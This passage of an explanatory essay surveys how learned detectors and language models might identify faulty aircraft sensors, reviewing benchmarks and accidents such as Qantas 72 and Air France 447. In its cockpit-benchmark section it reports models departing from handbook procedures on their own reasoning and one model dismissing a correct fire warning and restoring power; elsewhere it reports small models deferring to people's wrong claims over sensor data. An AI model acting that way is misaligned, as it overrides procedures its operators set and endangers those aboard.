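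The other experiments are less helpful because Koopman and Zammit-Mangion (2024) compare two versions of their own network, and Ghanipoor and colleagues don't compare theirs with another detector. None of these studies tests a network and hand-written monitors like Boeing's on the same faults. NADIR aimed to fill part of this gap. EASA's *Enhanced fault detection and diagnosis solutions for air data systems* describes a plan to test the most promising detectors, whether based on equations, data or both, on one airliner simulator. EASA's *NADIR Final dissemination event* (2026) gives 27 May as the date for presenting the final results.

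### Relations no engineer would write down

The best argument for learned detectors is that engineers do not know all the relevant equations. A Kalman filter needs a model of the aircraft, and Lima Lopes and colleagues point out that models of lift and engine thrust can differ considerably from real flight. A network can learn these differences from data. It can also combine faint signs that mean little individually. In the Cessna records, which contain 23 measurements at each moment, Chen and colleagues found that fault-free and faulty flights looked much alike in the largest patterns of variation and differed most clearly in the 12th to 18th largest.

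*Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements* (Smith, Swift and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to estimate speed and angle of attack from the vibrations that rushing air causes in a vehicle's skin. At Sandia National Laboratories, the researchers fixed a row of 48 vibration sensors to the inside of a hollow steel cone and placed it in a wind tunnel at five and eight times the speed of sound. The network used 16 milliseconds of vibration data, or 192,000 numbers, for each estimate. After smoothing, its average error in the angle was 0.44° and its largest was 1.59°.

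No engineer would write a rule that turns 192,000 vibration readings into an angle of attack. If the method worked on an airliner, it would also give an independent check on the vanes that voting among more vanes cannot provide, because sensors inside the skin would not share the vanes' exposure to rain and ice.

But an airliner flies far more slowly than the air in that tunnel, and the method also depended on its training data. The researchers trained the network on the beginning and end of each run and tested it on the middle. When they withheld more of the runs in which the angle changed, the network saw fewer of the intermediate angles and its errors grew. Smith and colleagues leave open whether the network had learned the physics or had partly learned to recognise individual runs.

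Engineers can also use a network only for the part of the calculation they cannot write down. In one method from the 2024 review, a small network supplies the lift coefficient and a Kalman filter does the rest of the calculation. An engineer can then compare the network's output with the lift curve from wind-tunnel and flight tests, which is much easier than checking a network that evaluates every sensor at once.

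## General-purpose models and conflicting readings

Narrow detectors work only with the measurements their designers chose. A general-purpose model can also read text, including mechanics' notes and reports on past accidents, and combine it with the instrument readings.

The Perpignan accident shows how this could help. Anyone who knew that workers had rinsed the A320 without covering its angle-of-attack vanes would have suspected ice when two of the vanes stopped moving in freezing air. The aircraft's computers had no record of the rinsing, and no rule linked rinsing to the angle of attack.

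Text can also help answer questions that the instruments cannot. On the 70-tonne example aircraft, a vane that reads 0.6° too high and an extra 7 tonnes of weight produce the same readings at 250 knots. Suppose the two explanations seem equally likely until a maintenance note shows that mechanics replaced the vane the night before. If an offset is 20 times as likely in a newly fitted vane, the odds that the vane is wrong become 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 percent.

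Documents can also be wrong. The crew of the Lion Air flight before the crash did not mention the stick shaker's activation in their written report, and the photographs offered as proof of the vane test showed a different aircraft. A model that reads everything has more evidence, but it also has to identify and reject more that is false.

Researchers already propose language models for related work. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes assistants that plan routes around hazardous winds within the aircraft's performance limits, and a model that works out the landing order for arriving aircraft. Neither task requires the model to decide whether a flight instrument is wrong.

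### Emergencies in a simulated cockpit

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu et al., 2026) tested 12 language models on 73 emergency tasks in the simulated cockpits of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. An imaginary captain flies the aircraft, while the model reads the instruments and operates the switches through software commands. The simulator also tracks hidden facts, such as whether a fire is still burning, and changes them only when the model has taken the necessary actions.

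A run succeeds only if the model reaches every goal of the handbook procedure and breaks no safety rule. Correcting a switch later doesn't cancel an earlier violation. The researchers ran every task three times with each model. The table shows the four best models and the weakest one.

| Model | Successful runs | Tasks with three successes out of three | Runs without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
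| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

In two thirds of the 1,604 failed runs, the model completed every item the researchers had marked as critical but left others undone.

The researchers withheld the handbook procedures, so the models had to recall them. An aircraft maker would presumably supply the handbook, and the scores might then be much higher. But the models also had trouble beyond recall. In four of the 12 kinds of emergency, several models gave the same sensible-sounding reason for departing from the handbook. After an alternator failure, for example, they reasoned that pilots need radios and navigation, so they left on a set of avionics that the Cessna's handbook says to switch off. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40 percent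 of runs on the 20 tasks covering these four kinds of emergency, and in 80 percent on 20 other tasks that the weakest models had found equally hard. General knowledge seems to help less when a particular aircraft differs from the norm.

The emergencies in the test are engine failures, fires, electrical faults, landing gear that will not extend and a propeller that spins too fast. None involves a flight instrument giving a false reading. A model that treated every reading as correct would do no worse on the test, so the test cannot show whether a model would detect a false one.

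### A fire warning explained away

The test does show models rejecting a correct reading. One task involves an electrical fire in the Cessna. The handbook procedure is to switch off all electrical power, including the standby battery, close the vents and use the extinguisher. The crew may open the vents or restore power only when the fire is out.

In one run, DeepSeek-V4 Pro carried out almost all of these steps but left the standby battery armed, on the grounds that this was its normal setting, so the simulated fire kept burning. The model checked the warning panel five more times. The panel showed "ELECTRICAL FIRE" each time, but the model wrote that the warning "might just stay lit until we reset things". It opened the vents, turned the main power and both avionics circuits back on, and ended the run with the warning still lit. In another run, Qwen3.7 Max described the same warning as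 probably "latched", meaning that it stays on after its cause has gone.

Some warnings do latch, so the explanation was possible. But DeepSeek-V4 Pro could have tested it by comparing the switch positions with the procedure. It had read the standby battery's setting but left it unchanged. It relied on what its actions should have achieved, although the one instrument that showed otherwise was correct.

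The decision was poor even if the warning probably was latched. Obeying a false warning would do little harm, while ignoring a real one could be fatal, as with terrain warnings. Nine of the 12 models failed all 30 of their electrical-fire runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 14.

### Different answers to the same question

A voting rule gives the same result every time it receives the same three readings, but the language models' results often varied between runs of the same task. In 268 of the 876 combinations of model and task (30.6 percent), the three runs included both successes and failures. Yuan and colleagues recorded 25 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol left out a required step. In 22 of them, it carried out that step in another run of the same task, so it could evidently perform the step but did not do so reliably.

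Part of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The researchers had set it low but not to zero. Even at zero, a model on a company's servers can answer identical prompts differently. A frozen copy on board an aircraft could avoid that, but no two flights produce exactly the same readings, and small differences might still change its answer.

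Asking a model several times and taking the majority answer would remove many of the random omissions but few of the errors that it repeats across runs. This method has the same weakness as voting among vanes, because the answers all come from one design. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed to meet a goal or broke a safety rule, it made the same error in at least one of the other two runs 65 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for Qwen3.7 Max.

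Disagreement between a model's answers is still a useful warning. McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, had 12 models diagnose nine possible faults in a simulated espresso machine from eight sensors' readings. After each wrong guess, the model could take an action, read a sensor again and guess again. When a model's first guess was consistent, it needed 2.5 attempts on average. When the first guess varied widely, it needed 4.9, about as many as blind guessing by elimination takes. An aircraft system could therefore ask its model several times and take no action if the answers differ.

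Only one of the 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right more than 60 percent of the time on its first guess. The best models needed fewer than two attempts on average. A model could simply try again after a wrong guess about an espresso machine, but a wrong guess about a vane could disconnect a protection the aircraft needs.

### Predicting what a sensor should read

To recognise a false reading, a model needs some idea of the correct one. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PilotBench*, measured how well 41 language models predict the next state of an aircraft, using 708 segments of real flights by light aircraft. In a closer comparison, a specialised forecasting program had an average error of 7.0, while language models had errors between 11.3 and 13.6. (The average covers several flight quantities at once, so only the comparison is meaningful.)

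The difference was small in cruise and descent but larger in climb and on approach, where the language models' errors rose above 13 and the specialised program's stayed below 8. These are also dangerous phases for a false reading. Both 737 MAX aircraft were climbing away from the airport when false readings from their vanes triggered MCAS, and the Turkish Airlines 737 was on approach when its radio altimeter failed.

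Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a more detailed test, *FLY-EVAL++*, using the same flights. They excluded 45 of 66 models because they did not reliably give complete answers in the required format, and scored the other 21 separately for accuracy and safety. The safety score depends on whether an error is large enough to affect a decision. For example, an airspeed error below half a knot earns full marks, and one of five knots or more earns none.

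DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 3 Pro were within one point of each other on accuracy but scored 64.5 and 92.7 percent on safety, so a good average can hide errors in the quantities that matter most. The best models did worse when predicting further ahead. Gemini 3 Pro's safety score fell to 75.2 percent when it forecast three steps instead of one. Models did much better on one-step forecasts when they received a short history of the flight instead of a single moment, and all 21 then scored at least 94 percent overall.

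A flight history that contains a fault can mislead a model. If a vane has read 4° for the past minute, the obvious forecast is 4° again. If the vane is frozen, that forecast matches its reading and the residual is zero. To catch the fault, the model has to predict the vane's reading from the other instruments, as the lift equation does. Neither test required this, and *FLY-EVAL++* excludes emergencies.

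A language model could use the results of Boeing's monitors, a Kalman filter or the lift equation instead of doing the arithmetic itself. When those results conflict with each other or with the model's own interpretation of the data, it could judge which to trust.

### Choosing between two sources

In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) tested this kind of choice on a simulated chemical plant. Seven language models were given a numerical summary of 52 plant measurements from each of 150 simulated runs and had to decide whether the plant was working normally or had one of five faults. A specialist, a small statistical program trained on 300 other runs, made its own diagnosis. Each model answered once alone, once more with no new information (to check for random variation), and once with the specialist's diagnosis added to the prompt.

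| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.7% |
| Language models with the specialist's diagnosis | 77.4% |
| Specialist alone | 83.3% |
| Perfect choice between the two | 92.8% |

The perfect chooser in the last row is right whenever at least one source is right. The specialist's advice improved the language models by nearly 13 percentage points. Even so, the plant's operators would have done better by 5.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 12.0) using the specialist alone.

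Models can make two kinds of mistake when they combine sources. A missed correction occurs when the model keeps its own wrong answer even though the specialist is right. A harmful acceptance occurs when the model gives up a correct answer for the specialist's wrong one. The models missed 140 of 295 possible corrections, or 47 percent, and gave up 15 of 99 correct answers, or 15 percent. In 14 of those 15 cases, they copied a false alarm when the plant was working normally.

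On an aircraft, a missed correction would occur if a monitor correctly reported a faulty vane and the model rejected the report. A harmful acceptance would have occurred on the flight from Bilbao if a model had accepted the computers' incorrect finding that vane 3 was faulty.

The seven models behaved very differently:

| Model | Accepted the specialist's diagnosis when only the specialist was right | Kept its own diagnosis when only the model was right |
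|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all the advice it was given. Claude Opus 5.5 was as accurate as the specialist by itself, at 83.3 percent, but ignored the advice in all 15 cases where it would have helped. Choosing perfectly when to accept the advice would have raised its score to 93.3 percent. No model was good at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

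Changing the instructions reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other. When Kim told the models to weigh both sources without automatically deferring to either, harmful acceptances fell from 15 to 6, but missed corrections rose from 140 to 161. Reminding the models of their earlier diagnosis eliminated harmful acceptances but raised missed corrections to 215. More reasoning effort improved four models' unaided accuracy by 5.2 points, but their accuracy with the specialist's help rose by only 2.2 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

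The prompt described the specialist's diagnosis as a prior for the case, not as physical evidence. This wording might have encouraged the models to discount the diagnosis and so contributed to the missed corrections. Kim also chose a specialist that disagreed with the language models often enough to make the test informative, so another specialist might leave less room for improvement.

A separate experiment with bearings suggests that engineers could help by giving the models more specific diagnostic information. The models first saw a general summary of a bearing's vibrations, then a version that listed the frequencies each type of damage should produce and the strength of the vibration at each one. With the second version, most models were less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis after wrong advice. For an aircraft, the equivalent would be to supply the residual between the vane's reading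 and the lift equation's estimate along with the raw readings. But regrouping the chemical plant's measurements by subsystem, without adding new calculations, did not help.

Wu (2025) reports a more favourable result in *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture*, where a language model could override a simple probabilistic program that diagnoses machine faults. Accuracy on simulated data rose by more than 28 percentage points over the baseline. The language model also received diagnostic charts that the program did not use, which may explain part of the gain. A language model can improve on a weak specialised program, but the monitors and filters on an airliner are strong, so a language model added to them should be compared with how they perform alone.

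### A person's words against a sensor's numbers

Pilots and mechanics also tell a system what they think is happening, and they can be wrong. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) studied what four small language models do when a person contradicts a sensor, in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*. In a typical case, motion data from a wearable device show that someone is walking, but the person claims to be sitting at a desk. The model has to choose one of four answers, and the sensor is right in every case.

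The sensor data came in three forms. Motion data were raw numbers with technical labels. Smart-home data were logs that named the rooms where sensors had switched on. Health data were labelled measurements with the person's normal value beside them, such as a resting heart rate of 95 with a baseline of 65. The table shows how often each model gave the answer that the sensor supported:

| Form of the sensor data | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | GLM-4-9B | Qwen3-35B |
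|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw motion data | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Smart-home logs | 10% | 10% | 8% | 38% |
| Labelled health data | 55% | 5% | 25% | 52% |

The models' answers almost always matched the person's claim with raw motion data, but with health data, three of the four models' answers agreed with the sensor more often than with the person. The two tests differed in subject as well as in the form of the data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of form. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the sensor data as descriptions, Llama's overall accuracy rose from 4 percent to 15.5 percent, but Qwen3-4B's did not change.

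The researchers also examined the models' internal states. Raw numbers changed these states, but mostly in ways that had little effect on which answer a model chose. A person's claim had a stronger effect on the answer. Training to be agreeable can't be the full explanation, because the Llama model still followed the person's claim without that training.

The models may have been unable to interpret the data, which would leave them little basis for rejecting a person's confident claim. When two of them received sensor data without such a claim, they were right only 29 to 41 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four answers.

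These results do not show how a large current model would treat a pilot's statement. The four models have between 4 billion and 35 billion parameters, and the claims follow a few templates. The test includes no large commercial model and never rewards a model for doubting a sensor. But the practical lesson still applies to aircraft. At Bilbao, the first message from the ground suggested switching off air-data unit 3, while the three vane angles pointed to units 1 and 2. Anyone who builds a model for such a case should test whether it follows the message or the angles.

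### A fault under water

An autonomous underwater vehicle beneath sea ice cannot get outside help, so its own computers have to handle any fault. Halba, Cooper and Bellingham (2026), in *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery*, tested whether a language model could diagnose a fault that the designers had not planned for. In their simulation, the vehicle's centre of gravity suddenly moves forward by 5 millimetres or 5 centimetres, which pulls the nose down. The elevator can correct the small shift but not the large one.

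Ordinary software controls the vehicle throughout. When it detects abnormal behaviour, it sends the model the recent readings, and the model returns a ranked list of possible causes and a new plan. The right decision is to continue after the small shift and to abort after the large one. The researchers ran 480 trials with GPT-5.5 and three smaller models that could run without a network connection.

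GPT-5.5 included the shifted weight among its first three explanations in 85 to 90 percent of trials, depending on how much guidance the prompt contained. It ranked this explanation first in 43 to 75 percent. The best small model, Nemotron, included it among its first three in 60 to 78 percent of trials.

The smaller models often diagnosed an elevator fault instead. Several of Gemma 4's answers stated that the elevator was not following its commands, although the readings showed that it was. The answers from gpt-oss included many calculations, but these often came only after the diagnosis of an elevator fault and so did not test it. Comparing the elevator's commanded and measured positions would have been enough to rule out this fault.

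A good diagnosis did not guarantee a good decision:

| Shift and phase of the dive | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss | Nemotron | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift, cruise | 93% | 53% | 3% | 0% |
| Small shift, descent | 90% | 27% | 7% | 0% |
| Large shift, cruise | 100% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Large shift, descent | 33% | 80% | 83% | 100% |

Each figure is the share of correct decisions in 30 trials. Gemma 4 chose to abort every time, so its perfect scores on the large shift do not reflect any judgement. GPT-5.5 was the best model overall but chose wrongly in two thirds of the descent trials with a large shift. A descending vehicle normally points its nose down and goes deeper, which partly hides the fault.

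This experiment is close to the problem of a false flight sensor, since the model had to explain readings that didn't fit normal operation. But the vehicle's sensors all worked, so the model had to find what was wrong with the vehicle rather than decide which sensors to distrust.

### Response time and direct control

The three small models ran on one desktop graphics card. Gemma 4 took about 45 seconds per trial, and the other two took about four minutes. Gemma 4 ran without its reasoning mode because it sometimes never finished with that mode on. An A330 updates each angle of attack 16 times a second, so each vane would produce about 720 new values in the time the fastest model took to give one answer.

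Some accidents would still have allowed enough time for a model to answer. On the Ethiopian flight, an answer that took 45 seconds would have arrived half a minute before the first MCAS command, but one that took 250 seconds would have arrived almost three minutes after it. At Perpignan, the vanes were frozen for about 40 minutes before the crew began the fatal check, so even a slow model could have warned them. The Lion Air vane already had its offset throughout a flight on the evening before the crash, and a model could have studied those data overnight.

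Models that look things up as they go may need longer. GPT-5.6 Sol took an average of 13 turns and 51 software commands to complete a task in the simulated cockpit. At three seconds per turn, a task would take about 40 seconds. A large model on a distant server might answer faster than a small one on board, but then the aircraft would depend on a data link. In both the underwater study and the cockpit test, the language model had no continuous control, and ordinary software or the captain did the steering.

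Tests on robots give some idea of what happens without that separation. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot. Newer models had clearly improved, but even the leading ones at the time of the tests could not control a humanoid robot without such a controller.

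A model could judge sensors without directly controlling the aircraft. It could send a short message such as "ignore vane 1" to an ordinary control system, or show it to the pilots as advice.

### What newer models may change

Most of these tests used models that their makers have since surpassed. The strongest language models in *PilotBench* date from the time of GPT-4o, and those in *FLY-EVAL++* date from the time of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The cockpit test and the chemical-plant study included GPT-5.6 Sol. By December 2026, the leading public models were GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

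Newer models will probably do better on most of these tasks. In *FLY-EVAL++*, GPT-4o scored 63.4 percent on safety in one-step forecasts and GPT-5 scored 92.1 percent. The results on raw numerical sensor data are the least likely to hold for newer models, because the models tested were so small.

Other weaknesses may last longer. In the cockpit test, better models improved much less on tasks where general knowledge conflicts with the handbook. On the chemical plant, extra reasoning helped the models' own diagnoses more than their choice between sources. A newer model isn't always better at a particular diagnosis either. Claude Sonnet 5 needed 2.3 attempts on average to find the espresso machine's fault, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed 1.7.

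### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave a language model a set of flight instruments that contradicted each other and asked which one was wrong. There appears to be no published experiment that does. It would not be hard to design. Researchers could insert faults into simulated airliner flights, for which they know every true value, and include cases like these:

| Situation | Correct answer |
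|---|---|
| One vane reads 21° too high in a normal climb | That vane |
| Two vanes freeze at 4° and the third still works | The two that agree |
| Ice blocks all the pitot tubes | Every airspeed reading |
| A vane reads 0.6° high, or the aircraft is 7 tonnes too heavy | Impossible to tell yet |
| Rising air increases the angle of attack, and all sensors work | None |

The fourth case matters because a model should be able to recognise when the evidence is insufficient. The last case would reveal models that report a faulty sensor whenever someone asks them to look for one.

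The researchers would also have to vary the text, giving some flights an accurate maintenance note, some an irrelevant one and some a false one, such as a record of a vane test that never took place. If the model's answers improved with accurate notes and did not get worse with false ones, that would be evidence for the main advantage general-purpose models are supposed to have.

Famous accidents would make poor test cases. A language model's training data probably includes accounts of Lion Air flight 610, so the model could identify the left vane as faulty from memory. The cockpit test has the same problem, since the aircraft handbooks are public and Yuan and colleagues could not rule out that the models had been trained on them. New combinations of aircraft, weather and fault would avoid this.

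The researchers would have to run each model on every case many times, with a time limit, to measure inconsistent and late answers as well as wrong ones. They would also need a great many flights without faults, because a model that raised no false alarms in 300 such flights could still have a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, or about five a day for an airline with 500 daily flights.

Finally, the same flights should go to hand-written monitors, a Kalman filter, and the language model with the monitors' results in its prompt. The chemical-plant study shows why the last comparison is necessary. A language model with good monitors could easily do much better than one without them and still do worse than the monitors by themselves.

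## Why designers prefer predictable rules

Many designers of flight controls would choose hand-written monitors over a learned system, even if the learned system identified faulty sensors more often, because they can work out in advance what a monitor will do. They have good reasons for this preference, but predictable rules have also failed in conditions their authors did not foresee.

### What predictability covers

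Engineers may mean several different things when they call a system predictable:

- Repeatability: the same input always gives the same output.
- Bounded response time: the output always arrives within a known limit, such as a hundredth of a second.
- Known stability margins: engineers know how far conditions can change before a control loop starts to oscillate out of control.
- Traceability: engineers can trace each piece of behaviour to a written requirement.
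- Anticipation: pilots can tell what the system will do next.

As a numerical example of stability margins, suppose a control loop starts 2° from its target, and each correction changes the angle by k times the error. The value of k depends on the gain and on how strongly the aircraft responds to its control surfaces.

| k | Error after each correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2°, 1°, 0.5°, 0.25° | Settles |
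| 1.5 | 2°, −1°, 0.5°, −0.25° | Overshoots, then settles |
| 2.5 | 2°, −3°, 4.5°, −6.75° | Swings more and more widely |

The stability limit is k = 2. A loop with k = 0.5 therefore has a margin of four, meaning the aircraft could respond four times as strongly as expected before the loop became unstable. Delay reduces the margin. If each correction uses a measurement one step old, the limit falls to k = 1 and the margin to two.

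A frozen neural network, whose parameters no longer change, can easily be repeatable and fast but still give wrong answers. A network with four inputs, 20 internal units and four outputs performs 160 multiplications for every set of readings, so it always takes about the same time. The small network from the earlier example trained only on flights in still air, and in a 50-knot headwind it flags a working satellite receiver as faulty every time.

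No requirement specified this behavior. The designers can write a requirement for the whole network, such as "flag any vane that is wrong by more than 3°", but they cannot trace it to individual parameters. An engineer who looks for the cause of the false alarm finds 160 numbers that training adjusted together, none of which represents the wind. A pilot could not anticipate the alarm either, unless testers had already found the problem and described it in the manual.

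Engineers can calculate stability margins for some networks. If a proof limits how steeply a network's output can change with its input, they can treat that limit as the highest possible gain. But a large language model may not even have a maximum response time. In the underwater experiment, one model sometimes failed to finish its answer when its reasoning mode was on.

### The argument for simplicity

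One reason to prefer simple rules is that a system with fewer possible states should contain fewer design errors. Ten true-or-false conditions have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. The ATSB quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who argues that design faults often come from interactions nobody anticipated, and that they become more likely as the number of possible behaviours grows.

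The same investigation report, however, quotes a warning from the UK's Health and Safety Commission that even surprisingly small programs must be assumed to contain faults. Extra complexity can also prevent accidents. Flight envelope protection, for example, adds many states to an aircraft's computers, but it stops pilots from stalling the plane. Airbus told the investigators that modern airliners have lower accident rates than earlier generations, despite their more complex systems. Engines, navigation and training have improved too, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the systems.

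Simplicity should also help engineers find the errors that remain. They can list the modes of a short rule, then check each kind of input in each mode and what happens when the rule switches modes. For larger systems, they rely more on judgement. A common method is the fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. According to NASA research cited by the ATSB, safety engineers often draw substantially different fault trees for the same system.

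Finally, pilots can learn a simple system. They can remember that the autopilot disconnects when the airspeeds disagree, and practise flying without it. But a short rule can still surprise the crew. MCAS was simple enough to describe in a few sentences, yet the Lion Air pilots could not have learned it because their manual and training left it out.

A simple system is easier to design, analyse and learn, but engineers still have to do the analysis and tell pilots what they need to know.

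### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

NASA's X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, flew so high that its control surfaces had almost no air to work against. In denser air, the same movement of a surface had a large effect, so a fixed gain that suited one part of the flight could be much too weak or too strong in another.

The third X-15 had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which raised its own gain until it detected a small oscillation, then lowered it again. In terms of the table above, it searched for the limit of k during flight and was designed to stay close to it.

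On 15 November 1967 this aircraft crashed, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. An electrical disturbance during the climb had affected the controls and distracted him. The aircraft later drifted off its heading. One of his instruments could show either roll or sideslip, the sideways angle between the nose and the direction of travel, and he apparently mistook one for the other. His corrections turned the nose further from the direction of travel. The aircraft entered a spin at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound.

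The controller did most of its harm after the aircraft came out of the spin, at about 118,000 feet and in a steep dive. Adams might still have recovered, but the aircraft began to pitch violently up and down. The controller should have reduced its gain as the air became denser, but the oscillation prevented this, and the aircraft broke up.

Adams's mistake and the controller's failure were partly linked to the aircraft's other faults. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, conclude that electrical, flight-control and instrument failures strongly affected both the pilot's decisions and the aircraft's motion. They also blame design oversights in the cockpit's displays and controls.

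The accident is a good reason to distrust a controller that changes itself in flight without proof that it will remain stable, but it is weaker evidence against adaptive control in general. Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* describes the systems NASA had flown as experimental or prototype designs that nobody had seriously tried to optimise. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the conditions of the accident in a detailed simulation, then used mathematics developed after the accident to design an adaptive controller that they could prove correct. Such a proof holds only as far as its model matches the real aircraft.

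The MH-96 also differed from most of the learned systems described so far. People wrote its rule for adjusting the gain, and it did not train on past flights. It changed its gain during flight, while a frozen network's parameters stay fixed. The closest parallel is the fault detector by Taheri and colleagues, which keeps learning during use.

### Qantas flight 72 and the 1.2-second filter

The A330's angle-of-attack filter was a fixed rule, and it failed because of the timing of its inputs. The flight control computers checked the three vanes' readings 25 times a second. They used the middle of three values for most flight data, but the vanes' positions made this unsuitable for angle of attack. Vane 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and vanes 2 and 3 were close together on the right. In a sideslip, vanes 2 and 3 could both be wrong in the same direction, which would make the middle value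 wrong too.

The computers therefore used the average of vanes 1 and 2, and limited how quickly this average could change. They handled a suspect reading as follows:

1. If vane 1 or vane 2 differed too much from the middle of the three readings, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the difference lasted for more than one second, they rejected the air data from that vane's unit for the rest of the flight.
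3. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they took a new average and accepted it without comparing the vanes or limiting the change.
4. They then returned to normal operation and limited the rate of change again.

This worked for a single spike, which would be over before the computers took the new average, and for a lasting fault, because the computers would reject the unit after one second. It failed if one short spike started the 1.2-second period and another was present when it ended.

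That happened on 7 October 2008, when the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet. The table shows the values with which Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation:

| Moment | Vane 1 | Vane 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First spike begins | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| Between the spikes | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 seconds after the first spike began | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
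| About 0.4 seconds later, second spike ends | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

The rate limit, which normally kept out sudden errors, now slowed the return to the correct value. The false angle triggered two automatic functions. High-angle protection moved the elevator 4° nose-down, and a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed added another 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's stick had no effect on pitch.

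The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 690 feet before the captain began to regain height. Almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. The ATSB found that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 needed hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers had been seated without their seat belts fastened. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

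A larger error would have done less harm, because the computers would have switched to alternate law and turned off the high-angle protection if the average had exceeded 30°. With vane 2 at 2.3°, that would have required a spike of about 58°. Few pilots would have expected this behaviour, although it follows directly from the rules.

Airbus introduced the flaw while trying to fix another one. It had started with the A320's method. During a test flight of an A340 in December 1991, vanes 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected vane 1, which was correct. Airbus's engineers then redesigned the method and added the 1.2-second period. They considered this the longest time the aircraft could rely on an old angle while manoeuvring, so they made the computers take a new reading at the end of it.

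Each flight control computer had two channels, which checked each other's results. A different team had written each channel's software, partly to guard against coding errors. But both teams had worked from the same specification, so both versions contained the flaw.

The ATSB thinks engineers could probably have found the flaw through analysis if they had systematically examined every kind of input in each mode, especially during changes of mode. The search could have been small. At 25 readings a second, a first spike can last from 1 to 24 readings without causing a rejection. If a second spike of fixed length starts up to 40 readings after the first, there are only 24 × 40 = 960 combinations to simulate.

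The need to test pairs of spikes is clearer in hindsight. Airbus knew that spikes occurred, but had seen very few on any one flight, and the maker of the air-data unit had not identified this type of failure. In more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, the flaw is known to have caused a pitch-down only on this flight.

### Air France flight 447

On Qantas flight 72 the computers acted on false data, but on Air France flight 447 they detected that the data were unreliable and handed control to the pilots. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes. All 228 people on board died. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes how the control rules operated and how the crew responded.

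The A330's computers vote among the three airspeeds, but they use a separate rule to detect blockages that affect several pitot tubes at once. If the airspeed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second, the computers switch to alternate law.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust. The airspeed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The computers had detected the problem and stopped using the bad data, as their designers intended. But the pilots received no message that the airspeeds disagreed and saw only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law.

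The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. One soon said they had lost the speeds, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The pilot flying raised the nose to 11° within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, at up to 7,000 feet per minute, and its speed fell quickly. The other pilot told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough.

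The stall warning began to sound continuously at 2:10:51. The pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again, which deepened the stall. By the time the captain returned, at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was descending at close to 10,000 feet per minute. The left airspeed reading had been wrong for only 29 seconds and the right one for at most 61. The aircraft hit the sea more than three minutes after the last airspeed reading recovered from the icing.

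Another rule turned off the stall warning if all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angles of attack as invalid. A vane needs enough airflow to line up correctly, so the rule prevented false warnings. But in a deep stall, the measured airspeed can fall below 60 knots even at high altitude. Soon after the captain returned, the warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds, although the angle of attack was above 40°.

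For the rest of the flight, the warning came and went in a misleading way:

| Pilot's action | Angle of attack | Measured airspeed | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the nose | Falls, but stays above 35° | Rises above 60 knots | Starts |
| Raises the nose | Increases | Falls below 60 knots | Stops |

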